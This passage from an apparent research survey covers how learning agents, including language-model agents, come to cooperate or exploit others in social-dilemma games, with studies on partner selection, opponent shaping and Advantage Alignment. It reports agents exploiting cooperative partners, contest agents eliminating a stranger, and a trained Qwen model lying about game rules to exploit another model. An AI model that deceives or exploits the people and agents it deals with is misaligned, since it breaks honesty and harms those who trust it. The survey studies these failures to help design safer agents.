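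The mixed results in the other two games partly reflect unfinished learning. In this Stag Hunt, a selfish agent earns 5 by cooperating with a steady cooperator and 4 by defecting, so the agents that exploited their partners also lowered their own reward. The random phase at the start is a likely cause. Against a partner that moves at random, cooperating and defecting both earn 3 on average in Stag Hunt, and the same is true in Chicken, so the selfish agent had no reason early on to prefer either move. When its partner was a fixed program that always cooperated, the selfish agent learned to cooperate in Stag Hunt.

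Equality agents also exploited cooperative partners in 15–20% of the Prisoner's Dilemma runs, even though their own reward function gives mutual cooperation a higher score. They no longer did this when trained for 50,000 rounds.

### Populations that choose their partners

The agents in these pairs could not leave a bad partner. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) let agents that cared only about their own payoff see one another's previous moves and choose whom to play. They learned to cooperate. An agent earns more from a partner that cooperates, so agents that have just cooperated attract more partners.

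This mechanism depends on everyone wanting a cooperative partner, which may not hold when agents have different values. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, tested populations of 16 agents with nine types of values. Besides the selfish agent and four prosocial ones (utilitarian, deontological, equality and kindness), they included four malicious types with reversed rewards:

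- the anti-utilitarian agent tries to minimise the two players' total payoff;
- the malicious deontological agent earns 5 for defecting against a partner that has just cooperated;
- the inequality agent earns more the further apart the payoffs are;
- the aggressive agent earns 5 whenever it defects.

There were nine populations, one for each type of agent. Each had eight agents of that type and one of every other type. In every episode, each agent saw the last move of each of the other 15, chose one of them and played a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1. The chosen agent could not refuse. Each agent had one neural network for choosing partners and another for playing, and both learned from the agent's own reward. The researchers trained each population for 30,000 episodes and ran it 20 times.

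Cooperation was highest, at about 70%, with a utilitarian or kind majority. With a kind majority, it rose early, fell to about 60% around episode 9,000, and then recovered as many agents learned to avoid defectors. Cooperation settled at about 60% with a deontological majority, was lower with an equality majority, and was lowest with an anti-utilitarian majority.

Prosocial agents generally earned fewer game points than selfish and malicious ones, so a population can cooperate a good deal and still leave its most cooperative members worse off.

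The lone selfish agent mostly defected, even among utilitarians, where its cooperation fell to about 10% in the second half of training. Among equality agents, it cooperated nearly 40% of the time. It may have cooperated more there because equality agents have reason to match a partner's move, which would make cooperating with them more worthwhile, but the experiment did not isolate this cause. The equality majority also fell short of its own ideal, as its average equality score stayed below 0.7, and mutual defection contributed as much to that score as mutual cooperation.

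### Why norm-following agents chose to meet defectors

The deontological agents learned to cooperate almost all the time. The 60% figure arose because they tended to choose anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, which then defected against them. The deontological agents earned the fewest game points of any type, while the partners they chose did especially well.

The cause is the deontological agent's only incentive, a 5-point penalty for defecting against a partner that has just cooperated. Even a well-trained agent made a random move 5% of the time, and half of those moves were defections. It therefore broke the norm in about 2.5% of rounds with a cooperative partner, for an average penalty of 0.125 points a round. It could not break the norm with a partner that had just defected. The network for choosing partners learned from these rewards, so it came to favour defectors. The anti-utilitarian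 and aggressive agents were the most dependable defectors.

In the earlier experiments with pairs, deontological agents defected in about half of the runs against a program that always defected, but in the population they nearly always cooperated. A network that learns to rate defection poorly after a partner cooperates may also rate it slightly lower after a partner defects. Both moves earn the same moral reward in that case, so a small difference would be enough to make the agent cooperate. When an agent cooperated with a defector, it earned 0 in the game and its partner earned 4, but it received no moral penalty.

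The table shows the same calculation for every type, assuming that the partner repeats its last move and the agent makes its own best move. It includes random moves only in the deontological row, where they determine the result.

| Agent's values | Reward from choosing a cooperator | Reward from choosing a defector | Better partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 4 | 1 | cooperator |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 4 | cooperator |
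| Deontological | −0.125 | 0 | defector |
| Equality | 1 | 1 | either |
| Kindness | 5 | 5 | either |
| Anti-utilitarian | −4 | −2 | defector |
| Malicious deontological | 5 | 0 | cooperator |
| Inequality | 1 | 1 | either |
| Aggressive | 5 | 5 | either |

The choices Tennant and colleagues observed broadly fit these figures. Anti-utilitarian agents avoided the deontological majority and preferred the aggressive agent, because mutual defection gives the lowest total. Malicious deontological agents looked for partners they could betray.

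The deontological norm was too narrow because it covered how an agent treats a cooperator but not whom it chooses to meet. An agent can satisfy such a norm by avoiding the situations in which it applies, much as a person can avoid breaking promises by never making any. The experiments with pairs did not reveal this flaw because the agents could not choose their partners. The preference for avoiding cooperators also depends on the agent sometimes moving at random. Without random moves, the expected penalty would be 0 with either partner.

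### What another norm or partner rule might change

A small change to the reward would reverse this incentive. Suppose the agent gains 5 for cooperating with a cooperator, instead of losing 5 for betraying one. Once the agent meets a cooperator, cooperation is still worth 5 points more than defection, so its best move is the same. But meeting a cooperator is now worth about 4.9 on average and meeting a defector is worth 0, so the agent should seek out cooperators. A penalty and a reward can therefore lead an agent to treat a given partner the same way but prefer opposite kinds of partner.

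Tennant and colleagues' experiments don't show what would happen under a norm of answering defection with defection. If the agent also lost 5 for cooperating with a defector, it would risk the same penalty with both kinds of partner. It would no longer have a reason to prefer defectors and would stop giving them points, but it would still have no reason to prefer cooperators.

Punishment may work better when agents can choose partners. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), populations with both punishment and partner choice came to prefer cooperators and "just punishers", and ended up cooperating more than populations with direct punishment alone. Adding partner choice to third-party punishment slowed learning slightly, perhaps because agents had more to learn.

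Another option is to set the rule for keeping or leaving a partner in advance instead of letting agents learn it. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) analyses such rules mathematically for selfish learners. Under one of these rules, Out-for-Tat, two players stay together only if both cooperated. Otherwise, each draws a new partner at random.

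Let b be what a player gains when its partner cooperates, and c what it gives up by cooperating itself. In the game with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, b is 3 and c is 1. Suppose half of the population always cooperates and half always defects. A player that defects draws a new partner, who cooperates with probability 1/2. A player that cooperates keeps a cooperative partner and replaces a defector, so its next partner cooperates with probability 3/4. The difference of 1/4 is exactly the variance of the cooperation rates in the population. Over two rounds, the learner's incentive to cooperate is

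b × variance − 2c

If everyone behaves alike, the variance in cooperation rates is 0 and choosing partners achieves nothing. This variance cannot exceed 1/4, so with two rounds the formula requires b to exceed 8c. The paper gives a weaker bound of 4c. The payoffs above fall well short of 8c, but longer episodes relax the condition because agents benefit from a good partnership for more rounds.

Russell and colleagues proved that cooperation increases under Out-for-Tat if the initial variance is high enough, although it never becomes universal. The same holds for a rule that keeps two players together only if both defected, because it traps defectors with each other. If players always stay with their partner or always switch, the population ends in defection. Each agent in the model has a single probability of cooperating and cannot respond to its partner's last move, so the result for always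 staying does not apply to players that reciprocate.

Out-for-Tat would separate a deontological agent from an exploiter after one round, regardless of the agent's preferences, but it would not stop the agent from cooperating with the next defector it was paired with. The proof covers only selfish learners, so the effect on a population with mixed values is untested.

A designer could also let agents work out the norm themselves. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) presents COOPER, a method in which agents learn to assign reputations and to act on them at the same time. Reputations come from direct encounters and from gossip. This avoids a fixed norm with a loophole, but because the game reward is the only training signal, nothing pushes agents towards a moral norm unless it also earns them more reward. Learning to assign reputations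 and to act on them together can also be unstable, because each depends on the other.

### Meeting strangers in the Melting Pot contest

In all of these populations, agents learned alongside the partners they would later face. The 2023 Melting Pot contest tested whether agents could cooperate with strangers. Teams trained agents for four games, including Cleanup and a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma played on a map (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024, *Melting Pot Contest*). The organisers then mixed these agents with a "background population" of unfamiliar ones. In some scenarios the contestants' agents were the majority and hosted visitors, and in others they were the visitors.

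The final test used 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. A team's score was the average return of its own agents, scaled against earlier methods. Eight of the 23 teams beat the best of those methods.

The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each game, including ways to tell its own agents from strangers, instead of training its agents to cooperate. High-scoring teams often left the background agents with poor returns, and the problem was worst among teams with hand-written rules. In one video, two agents from the same team removed the only stranger from the game and then divided the territory between themselves.

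The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but the score directly measured only whether agents achieved their goals. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that future contests should use several measures of welfare, including the effect on the background population. They also noted that ranking teams game by game would have kept teams from winning by doing very well in a few games, as the top two did.

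Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, tried to separate cooperative abilities from general skill. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social demands it made, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. Tešić and colleagues kept seven demands that tended to go with lower scores and estimated an ability from 0 to 1 for each. They also estimated a "base chance" for each entry, which replaces an ability where a scenario does not demand it. The model multiplies the seven resulting numbers to get an expected score.

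Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, so they did better in scenarios that made none of these demands. But some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity, following conventions and dealing with newcomers. The researchers suggest that leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought little benefit.

For example, the winner's best entry had an estimated base chance of 0.837 and an estimated reciprocity of 0.416. The estimates for an entry from Team 11, a low-scoring team, were 0.743 and 0.668.

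| Entry | Expected score with no demands | Expected score if only reciprocity is required |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Team 11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

When a scenario requires reciprocity, the winner's expected score falls by half and that of Team 11's entry by only a tenth, but the winner is still ahead. An entry can also get a high ability estimate because its score was already low. An agent that scored 0.125 in every scenario, perhaps because it played badly everywhere, would get about 0.74 for reciprocity, far more than the winner. The profiles are therefore better evidence that high scores did not require reciprocity than that low-scoring agents were good at it.

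The labels limit the analysis further. Partner choice, ostracism and time pressure appeared in exactly the same scenarios, so the data cannot show whether an agent was good at choosing partners or just quick. Some demands appeared in only a few scenarios, and the labels predicted scores poorly for several entries. Tešić and colleagues interpreted only the profiles of entries whose scores their model predicted reasonably well.

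The contest's successor used language-model agents that interact in a text-based simulation called Concordia. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a test of how well an agent finds and uses opportunities for mutual gain with a range of unfamiliar partners.

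## Can agents learn to cooperate without being exploited?

An agent that cooperates with everyone is easy to exploit, as happened to the kind and norm-following agents of Tennant and colleagues. An agent that always defects can't be exploited, but it misses the rewards of mutual cooperation. An agent can avoid both problems by cooperating conditionally, as in tit-for-tat, where it cooperates with partners that cooperate and stops cooperating with those that defect.

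*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) measures this with two probabilities. Reciprocation is how often a model cooperates after its partner cooperates, and forgiveness is how often it cooperates after its partner defects. A "strict reciprocator" scores above 0.60 on reciprocation and below 0.10 on forgiveness. An unconditional cooperator would score 1 on both.

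Language models do not reliably reciprocate without special training. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), the models' choices depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's. Four models cooperated more after a partner cooperated than after it defected, but Qwen did the opposite. A model that mostly repeats its own moves may keep cooperating with a partner that defects.

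### Tit-for-tat without labelled moves

In a game such as Coins, no move is labelled "defect", so an agent has to work out whether its partner is cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich built an agent for this purpose, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which learns two policies in advance. They trained the cooperative policy by rewarding each agent in a pair with the sum of both players' scores, and the defecting policy by rewarding each agent with only its own score.

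amTFT starts each game with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of what its partner gains by not cooperating. When the partner makes an unexpected move, amTFT simulates how the game would continue after that move and after the move a cooperator would have made. It adds the difference in the partner's average score to the total. Once the total passes a threshold, amTFT defects for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then cooperates again.

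Because amTFT judges a partner by its gains instead of its moves, it tolerates a partner that takes an unusual but harmless route to a coin. The researchers compared it with a "Grim" agent that defects forever after its partner departs from Grim's own cooperative policy. In Coins, two Grim agents scored 2 points each, the same as two defectors. Two amTFT agents scored 63 each, close to the 68 scored by two unconditional cooperators.

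Against a defector, amTFT earned 16 points less than another defector would have, while an unconditional cooperator earned 58 less. A partner of amTFT earned 33 points more by always cooperating than by always defecting, but a partner of an unconditional cooperator earned 41 points less by always cooperating. This explains why the selfish learner described earlier learned to cooperate with a reciprocating partner and exploit a generous one.

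A persistent defector can still exploit amTFT each time amTFT returns to cooperation. Harsher punishment would reduce the defector's gain but make the agent's mistakes more damaging. The method also requires an estimate of the partner's rewards and a definition of cooperation chosen in advance. Lerer and Peysakhovich defined cooperation as achieving the highest total score, which they considered reasonable for symmetric games but possibly wrong for others.

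### Influencing how a partner learns

The amTFT agent reciprocates according to a hand-written rule. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) wanted reciprocity to emerge from learning instead. An ordinary learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the world, but if the partner is also learning, the agent's behaviour affects what the partner learns. Training methods that account for this effect are called opponent shaping, even when the "opponent" is a potential collaborator.

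Let θ¹ and θ² stand for the adjustable parameters of the two agents' policies, and V¹ and V² for their expected returns. An ordinary learner adjusts θ¹ to increase V¹(θ¹, θ²). Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, instead increases the return the agent can expect after its partner's next learning step, Δθ²:

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ V¹(θ¹, θ²) + Δθ² · ∂V¹/∂θ²

The last term estimates how much the partner's step will help or hurt the agent. LOLA assumes the partner moves in whatever direction raises its own return, so Δθ² = η × ∂V²/∂θ², where η is the size of the step. That direction depends on θ¹. If the agent repays cooperation with cooperation, the partner can increase its return by cooperating more.

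Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that gives each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 a round, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly learned tit-for-tat. The LOLA agents' rewards did not include each other's payoffs. The researchers describe similar agents in a version of Coins as cooperating "out of self-interest".

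When a LOLA agent played an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent earned −1.28 and the learner earned −1.54. Both did better than two ordinary learners playing each other, but the LOLA agent benefited more.

LOLA's assumption about its partner is wrong when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt in turn. Foerster and colleagues tried to exploit LOLA with an agent that anticipated a LOLA partner's learning, but this agent earned less than a second LOLA agent would have. They left open whether an adversary using a broader search could succeed.

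Shaping can also make exploitation worse. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one copy of a small Gemma model to shape another in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The copy being shaped updated its policy after every 20-round episode, while the shaper updated only after five episodes so that it could learn how its behaviour affected the other copy's training.

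After training, the shaper earned 3.96 points a round and its partner 0.10, whereas two ordinary learners earned 1 each. The partner's learning rule had led it to a far worse outcome than mutual defection. During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept its partner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly.

### How Advantage Alignment works

The computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to shape a partner with less computation, by changing the advantage, a quantity that many reinforcement learning methods already use. An agent's advantage is the return it can expect after the latest moves, minus the return it could expect on average in that situation. Training makes an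 action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's own advantage at time t with

A*(t) = A₁(t) + β × γ × S(t) × A₂(t)

where

S(t) = Σ γ^(t−k) × A₁(k), summed over all earlier times k

The terms are:

- A₁(t) is the agent's own current advantage, which is all that ordinary selfish training uses.
- A₂(t) is the partner's current advantage. It is positive if the latest moves are good for the partner.
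- S(t) is the discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages. It is positive if the interaction has been going well for the agent, with recent events counting most.
- β is the weight on shaping. At β = 0, the method becomes ordinary selfish training.
- γ is the discount factor, which also sets how quickly past advantages fade.

Suppose an action gives the agent an advantage of 0.5 and its partner an advantage of 1, and set β and γ to 1. If the discounted sum of the agent's past advantages is −2, the new advantage is 0.5 + (−2 × 1) = −1.5. Training makes the action less likely, even though it benefits both players. If the past sum is +2, the new advantage is 0.5 + (2 × 1) = 2.5, and training makes the action much more likely.

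The results are reversed for an action that gives the partner an advantage of −1:

| Agent's past advantages | Action helps the partner | Action harms the partner |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.5, less likely | 2.5, more likely |
| +2 | 2.5, more likely | −1.5, less likely |

The agent therefore learns to help its partner after good experiences and to harm it after bad ones. Duque and colleagues derived the formula by assuming that the partner favours actions with higher expected returns. If the partner helps the agent, the agent can encourage it to do so again by making the outcome good for it.

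The past sum is only a rough guide to how the partner has behaved, because an agent's advantages also reflect its own mistakes. The researchers also proved that the extra term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. This keeps good equilibria stable, but permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the term doesn't help the agents leave it once both are exactly there.

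In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Advantage Alignment produced agents that played much like tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also tested it in a seven-player Harvest game, replacing A₂ with the sum of the other players' advantages. Five copies of each trained agent played with two exploiters. The best Advantage Alignment agent scored 1.63 and the best alternative scored 0.94, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a strong selfish baseline scores 1.

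The weight β changed what the agents learned. At 0.5, most runs produced agents that ate apples as fast as possible. At 1, agents guarded a bush, fired at intruders and ate with moderate restraint. At 2, they left some apples on every bush and had the highest prosocial return, but greedy agents could exploit them. The agent that scored 1.63 guarded a bush, so its success depended partly on keeping others out.

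### Language models in Trust-and-Split

Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment to language models and tested it in three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds. One was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with neutral labels for the moves and a payoff of 5 for defecting against a cooperator. In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls, which can be worth more to one player than to the other. In Trust-and-Split, the players can also talk.

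In each round of Trust-and-Split, two players split ten coins after privately receiving different hands from rock, paper and scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both propose how many coins to keep. If the proposals add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. At the end of the round, the game reveals both hands and proposals, so each player can see whether the other lied.

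The players earn the most in total if they tell the truth and give every coin to the player with the winning hand. That player gets 100 points and the other gets 0, but each is equally likely to hold the winning hand, so each averages 50 a round. If both always ask for all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5.

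The researchers first used ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each agent maximised its own reward. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Every model became greedy in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they all started out more cooperative but lost this tendency during training. In Trust-and-Split, the models told the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins.

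Training on the sum of both players' rewards produced cooperators instead. The table compares average points per round in Trust-and-Split for these cooperators, the selfish agents and agents trained with Advantage Alignment. All are versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and the results are averages over eight training runs.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two selfish agents | 27.5 | 27.5 |
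| Two summed-reward agents | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed-reward and selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and summed-reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The summed-reward agents achieved almost the maximum together but earned only 17.5 against selfish agents. Against a partner that always asked for everything, an agent could still have averaged 25 by asking for every coin when it had the winning hand and giving up every coin when it had the losing hand. The summed-reward agents must therefore sometimes have asked for less even when the coins were worth more to them.

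A selfish agent gained very little by exploiting summed-reward agents. It earned 50.6 points, compared with the 49.9 that summed-reward agents earned when paired with each other, but it reduced its partner's score by more than 32 points.

Advantage Alignment agents earned less together than the summed-reward agents, but they were much harder to exploit. They earned 26.2 against a selfish partner, only 1.3 points less than a selfish agent would have earned in their place. The selfish partner did not benefit from exploiting them, since it earned 30.0, well below the 41.6 that two Advantage Alignment agents earned together.

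Piche and colleagues made two other changes to the training. They estimated advantages by comparing games that shared the same random events, such as the hands dealt. Without this change, average rewards in Trust-and-Split fell from 41 to 27. They also had agents play about half of their training games against earlier versions of themselves. When they removed this, rewards in Split No-Comm fell from 111 to 83, about what greedy play earns. When they kept both changes but removed the Advantage Alignment term, the agents in every run became greedy.

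Simply telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

### Opponents trained to exploit

An agent that does reasonably well against a fixed defector may still have weaknesses that a learning opponent can find. To test this, Piche and colleagues used ordinary selfish training to teach a Qwen model to play Trust-and-Split against a fixed partner.

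When the partner was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, the learner began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. Its strategy included the false statements about which hand wins that were described earlier. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B used its reasoning to do arithmetic and never questioned the false rule. A learner also began to exploit GPT-5 nano, though the researchers could afford only one run.

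When the fixed partner was an Advantage Alignment agent, the learner could not exploit it and learned to cooperate. In a sample game, the Advantage Alignment agent made a greedy proposal after its partner made one, then cooperated again once its partner did. Cooperating is the best response to this strategy.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of Advantage Alignment, because GPT-OSS-120B was not trained in the game and might have noticed the false rule with higher reasoning effort. But the summed-reward agents were trained in the game, and selfish agents still exploited them. Piche and colleagues do not guarantee robustness against every opponent, so a different kind of attack might still succeed.

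### How reliable is the training?

Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play. If those two averaged 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46, so the overall average of 41.6 is not typical of either group. The unsuccessful runs eventually began to produce incorrectly formatted text, which slowed training further.

The method also failed to transfer to another model family. The researchers trained Olmo3 7B Instruct on Trust-and-Split with the same settings, and all three runs broke down after roughly 400 steps and produced malformed text. They did not tune the settings for Olmo, so different settings might prevent the failure.

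Advantage Alignment agents also exploited unconditional cooperators to some extent. In Trust-and-Split, they earned 44.9 to the summed-reward agents' 37.1. The two greedy runs could explain this whole gap if the agents in those runs treated cooperators as the selfish agents did. But in Split No-Comm, Advantage Alignment agents earned 134 to the cooperators' 102.7, and two greedy runs would explain only a little over half of that gap.

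All three games have only two players, so an agent always knows whom to reward or punish. In a larger group, punishing a defector may also hurt cooperators. The version that Duque and colleagues used for seven players does not solve this problem. It adds up everyone else's advantages, so a bad experience with one player can lead an agent to harm another.

Finally, calculating A₂ during training requires access to the other agent's rewards. The trained agent no longer needs this information, but competing companies might be unwilling to share it.

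### Training without the partner's rewards

In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement by having an agent put itself in its partner's place. The agent predicts how its partner will respond to a move, uses its own experience to estimate what it would earn if the roles were reversed, and adds that estimate to its own expected return.

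Suppose an agent expects its partner to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, and gives equal weight to its own payoff and its payoff with the roles reversed. Cooperating is worth 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting is worth 4 + 0 = 4, so the agent cooperates. To learn a policy for punishing defectors, the agent subtracts the reversed-role payoff instead of adding it. Cooperating is then worth 0 and defecting 4.

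The agent switches between the two policies according to its partner's behaviour. Morri and colleagues report that one such agent can lead ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise defect. The agents must still see each other's actions, and the method works only if both players face the same kind of choices and rank the outcomes in the same way. The study covered only two-player games.

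*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) obtained cooperation by varying agents' training partners. The agents played 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, half against another learner and half against fixed strategies chosen at random. Each agent received only its own reward and had to work out from its partner's moves what kind of player it faced. The learners came to cooperate with each other, but they ended in mutual defection if they trained only with another learner or were told who their partner was.

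The researchers traced this cooperation to extortion. An agent that adapts to its partner during a game can be exploited by a partner that rewards it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking more for itself. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of an adaptive one learned to extort it this way. When two extorting agents then trained together, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both became cooperative.

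### Is self-interested cooperation moral?

Training with opponent shaping gives agents a reason to help a partner only if doing so improves the partner's later behaviour towards them. These agents resemble Kant's example of a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because honesty is good for business. Kant argued that the shopkeeper's action is right but has no moral worth, because it comes from self-interest instead of duty.

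Agents that cooperate out of self-interest can still benefit others, just as customers pay the same fair price whatever the shopkeeper's motive. Their cooperation may also last longer among selfish partners, since the unconditional cooperators in these experiments did badly against them. Reciprocity is also part of ordinary morality, and few people would blame someone for refusing to keep helping a cheat.

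The motive matters most when a partner cannot or will not retaliate. The Advantage Alignment agents in Split No-Comm took more than their share from unconditional cooperators, and Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper left its partner with almost nothing. By the distinction drawn at the start, these agents behave prosocially towards partners that reciprocate, but they do not have a prosocial preference.

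An agent that cooperates conditionally could still care about others and punish defectors to encourage them to cooperate. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested something close to this by changing the shaper's rewards so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome. The shaper then taught its partner to cooperate, and the partner earned 2.86 points a round instead of the 1 it would have earned from mutual defection.

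The choice of moral reward still mattered. A shaper given the utilitarian reward, the sum of both players' payoffs, cooperated while its partner defected. This reward favours cooperating even with a defector, whereas a reward for mutual cooperation gives an agent a reason to get its partner to cooperate too.

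## What if agents cannot see what others do or earn?

An agent that reciprocates needs to know what its partner did, and one trained to be fair usually needs to know what others earned. In most experiments so far, agents had this information. Many real agents would see only part of it or sometimes get it wrong, and even rare mistakes can do lasting damage.

### How a misread move undoes tit-for-tat

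Suppose two tit-for-tat players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, and each misreads the other's last move once in every 100 rounds on average. They start by cooperating. After about 50 rounds, player A mistakes B's cooperation for defection and defects in reply. In the next round, B copies that defection, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. From then on they take turns defecting, and each earns 4 and 0 alternately.

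This continues until one of them misreads again. If the player about to retaliate mistakes a defection for cooperation, both cooperate. If the other player mistakes cooperation for defection, both defect. These two errors are equally likely, so the pair is as likely to fall into mutual defection as to recover.

| Pattern | What one more misreading leads to | Share of rounds in the long run | Average payoff |
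|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | taking turns defecting | 1/4 | 3 |
| Taking turns defecting | mutual cooperation or mutual defection | 1/2 | 2 |
| Mutual defection | taking turns defecting | 1/4 | 1 |

A misreading by either player ends mutual cooperation and the two start taking turns defecting, but then only one player's misreading can restore cooperation. The pair therefore spends twice as long taking turns as cooperating. A defects alone in half of those rounds and B in the other half, so each of the game's four outcomes occurs a quarter of the time and the average payoff falls from 3 to 2.

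Rarer errors delay this decline but do not reduce it. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* gives the same result for players that read moves correctly but sometimes make the wrong move themselves. Two such players using tit-for-tat end up earning no more than two players that choose at random.

### What the remedies cost

Several strategies recover from mistakes better than tit-for-tat. The table shows how they do in the same game after one player defects by mistake. The third column gives the number of rounds, including the one with the mistake, before both players cooperate again.

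| Strategy | Rule | Rounds lost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous tit-for-tat | copy the partner, but forgive a third of defections at random | 3 on average | a constant defector earns 2 and leaves it 0.67 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | retaliate only after two defections in a row | 1 | a partner that defects every other round earns 3.5 and leaves it 1.5 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | repeat a move that earned 3 or 4, change one that earned 0 or 1 | 2 | a constant defector earns 2.5 and leaves it 0.5 |
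| Tit-for-tat with anti-tit-for-tat | after its own mistake, do the opposite of the partner's last move until cooperation returns | 3 | it has to know that it made a mistake |

More generosity shortens the retaliation but makes defecting more profitable. If generous tit-for-tat forgives a fraction g of defections, a constant defector earns 1 + 3g a round, which is less than the 3 from steady cooperation only if g is below 2/3. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) similarly finds that, when players move in turn, noise makes forgiveness essential, but others can exploit it if cooperation is not valuable enough.

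Tit-for-two-tats avoids randomness, but a partner that knows the rule can exploit it by defecting every other round. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes the strategy as resistant to exploitation, but this is true only against partners such as a constant defector, which gains in just the first two rounds.

Win-stay lose-shift may suit learning agents best. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses which strategies remain stable when both players keep learning from their own rewards. Tit-for-tat does not remain stable, because a patient learner facing it does better by cooperating unconditionally. Win-stay lose-shift can remain stable if players care enough about the future (a discount factor above 1/2). *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* finds that win-stay lose-shift resists rare errors when players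 move at the same time, but that no strategy with a one-round memory sustains cooperation as securely when they take turns.

Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, searched all 65,536 deterministic strategies that remember two rounds. They wanted a strategy that would restore cooperation with a copy of itself, prevent repeated exploitation, and earn more than an unconditional cooperator when paired with one. Only four met all three requirements, and the researchers chose the one that also recovers when both players make a mistake at once. They included the third requirement because unconditional cooperators can otherwise spread through a population and make it easy for defectors to enter. The chosen strategy therefore exploits unconditional cooperators, since it keeps defecting against a partner that does not retaliate.

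The strategy also handles misreadings worse than slips. A player that defects because it misread its partner believes its defection was justified, so it does not start the repair. Under the strategy's rules, the two players then take turns retaliating, as in tit-for-tat, until a later slip ends the cycle. Yi and colleagues therefore expect cooperation to survive misreadings only if they are much rarer than slips.

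With a longer memory, players can restore cooperation sooner after a mistake. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes CAPRI, a strategy based on the previous three rounds. A player that defects by mistake accepts one retaliatory defection, and then both cooperate again. But the number of possible deterministic strategies rises from 65,536 with two rounds of memory to about 2 × 10¹⁹ with three, so searching them all is no longer practical.

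### Judging a partner by results

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can tell from its own score what its partner did, because it earns 3 or 4 if the partner cooperated and 0 or 1 if the partner defected. *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) extended this idea to games where an agent cannot see its partner at all. The paper's agent cooperates as long as its own past rewards are about as high as they should be with a cooperative partner.

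The main test was a game called Fishery. Two agents live on opposite sides of a lake, and neither can see the other's side. Fish are young when they appear and mature as they swim across. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so an agent cooperates by letting young fish cross to its partner. An agent that catches everything gains a little but leaves its partner worse off, and the partner sees only that fewer mature fish arrive.

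The agent learns a cooperative and a defecting policy in advance, in the same way as amTFT, the researchers' earlier version of tit-for-tat. It then sets a threshold for its total reward at each time step:

threshold = (1 − α) × low total with a cooperator + α × average total with a defector

Both totals come from simulated games in which the agent itself cooperates. The "low total" is a low percentile of the results with a cooperator, which allows for ordinary bad luck. In an example from Fishery, Peysakhovich and Lerer used the 10th percentile and set α to 0.05. If the 10th percentile with a cooperator is 90 points by step 100 and the average with a defector is 30, the threshold is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 30 = 87. The agent defects if it has 87 points or fewer and cooperates otherwise.

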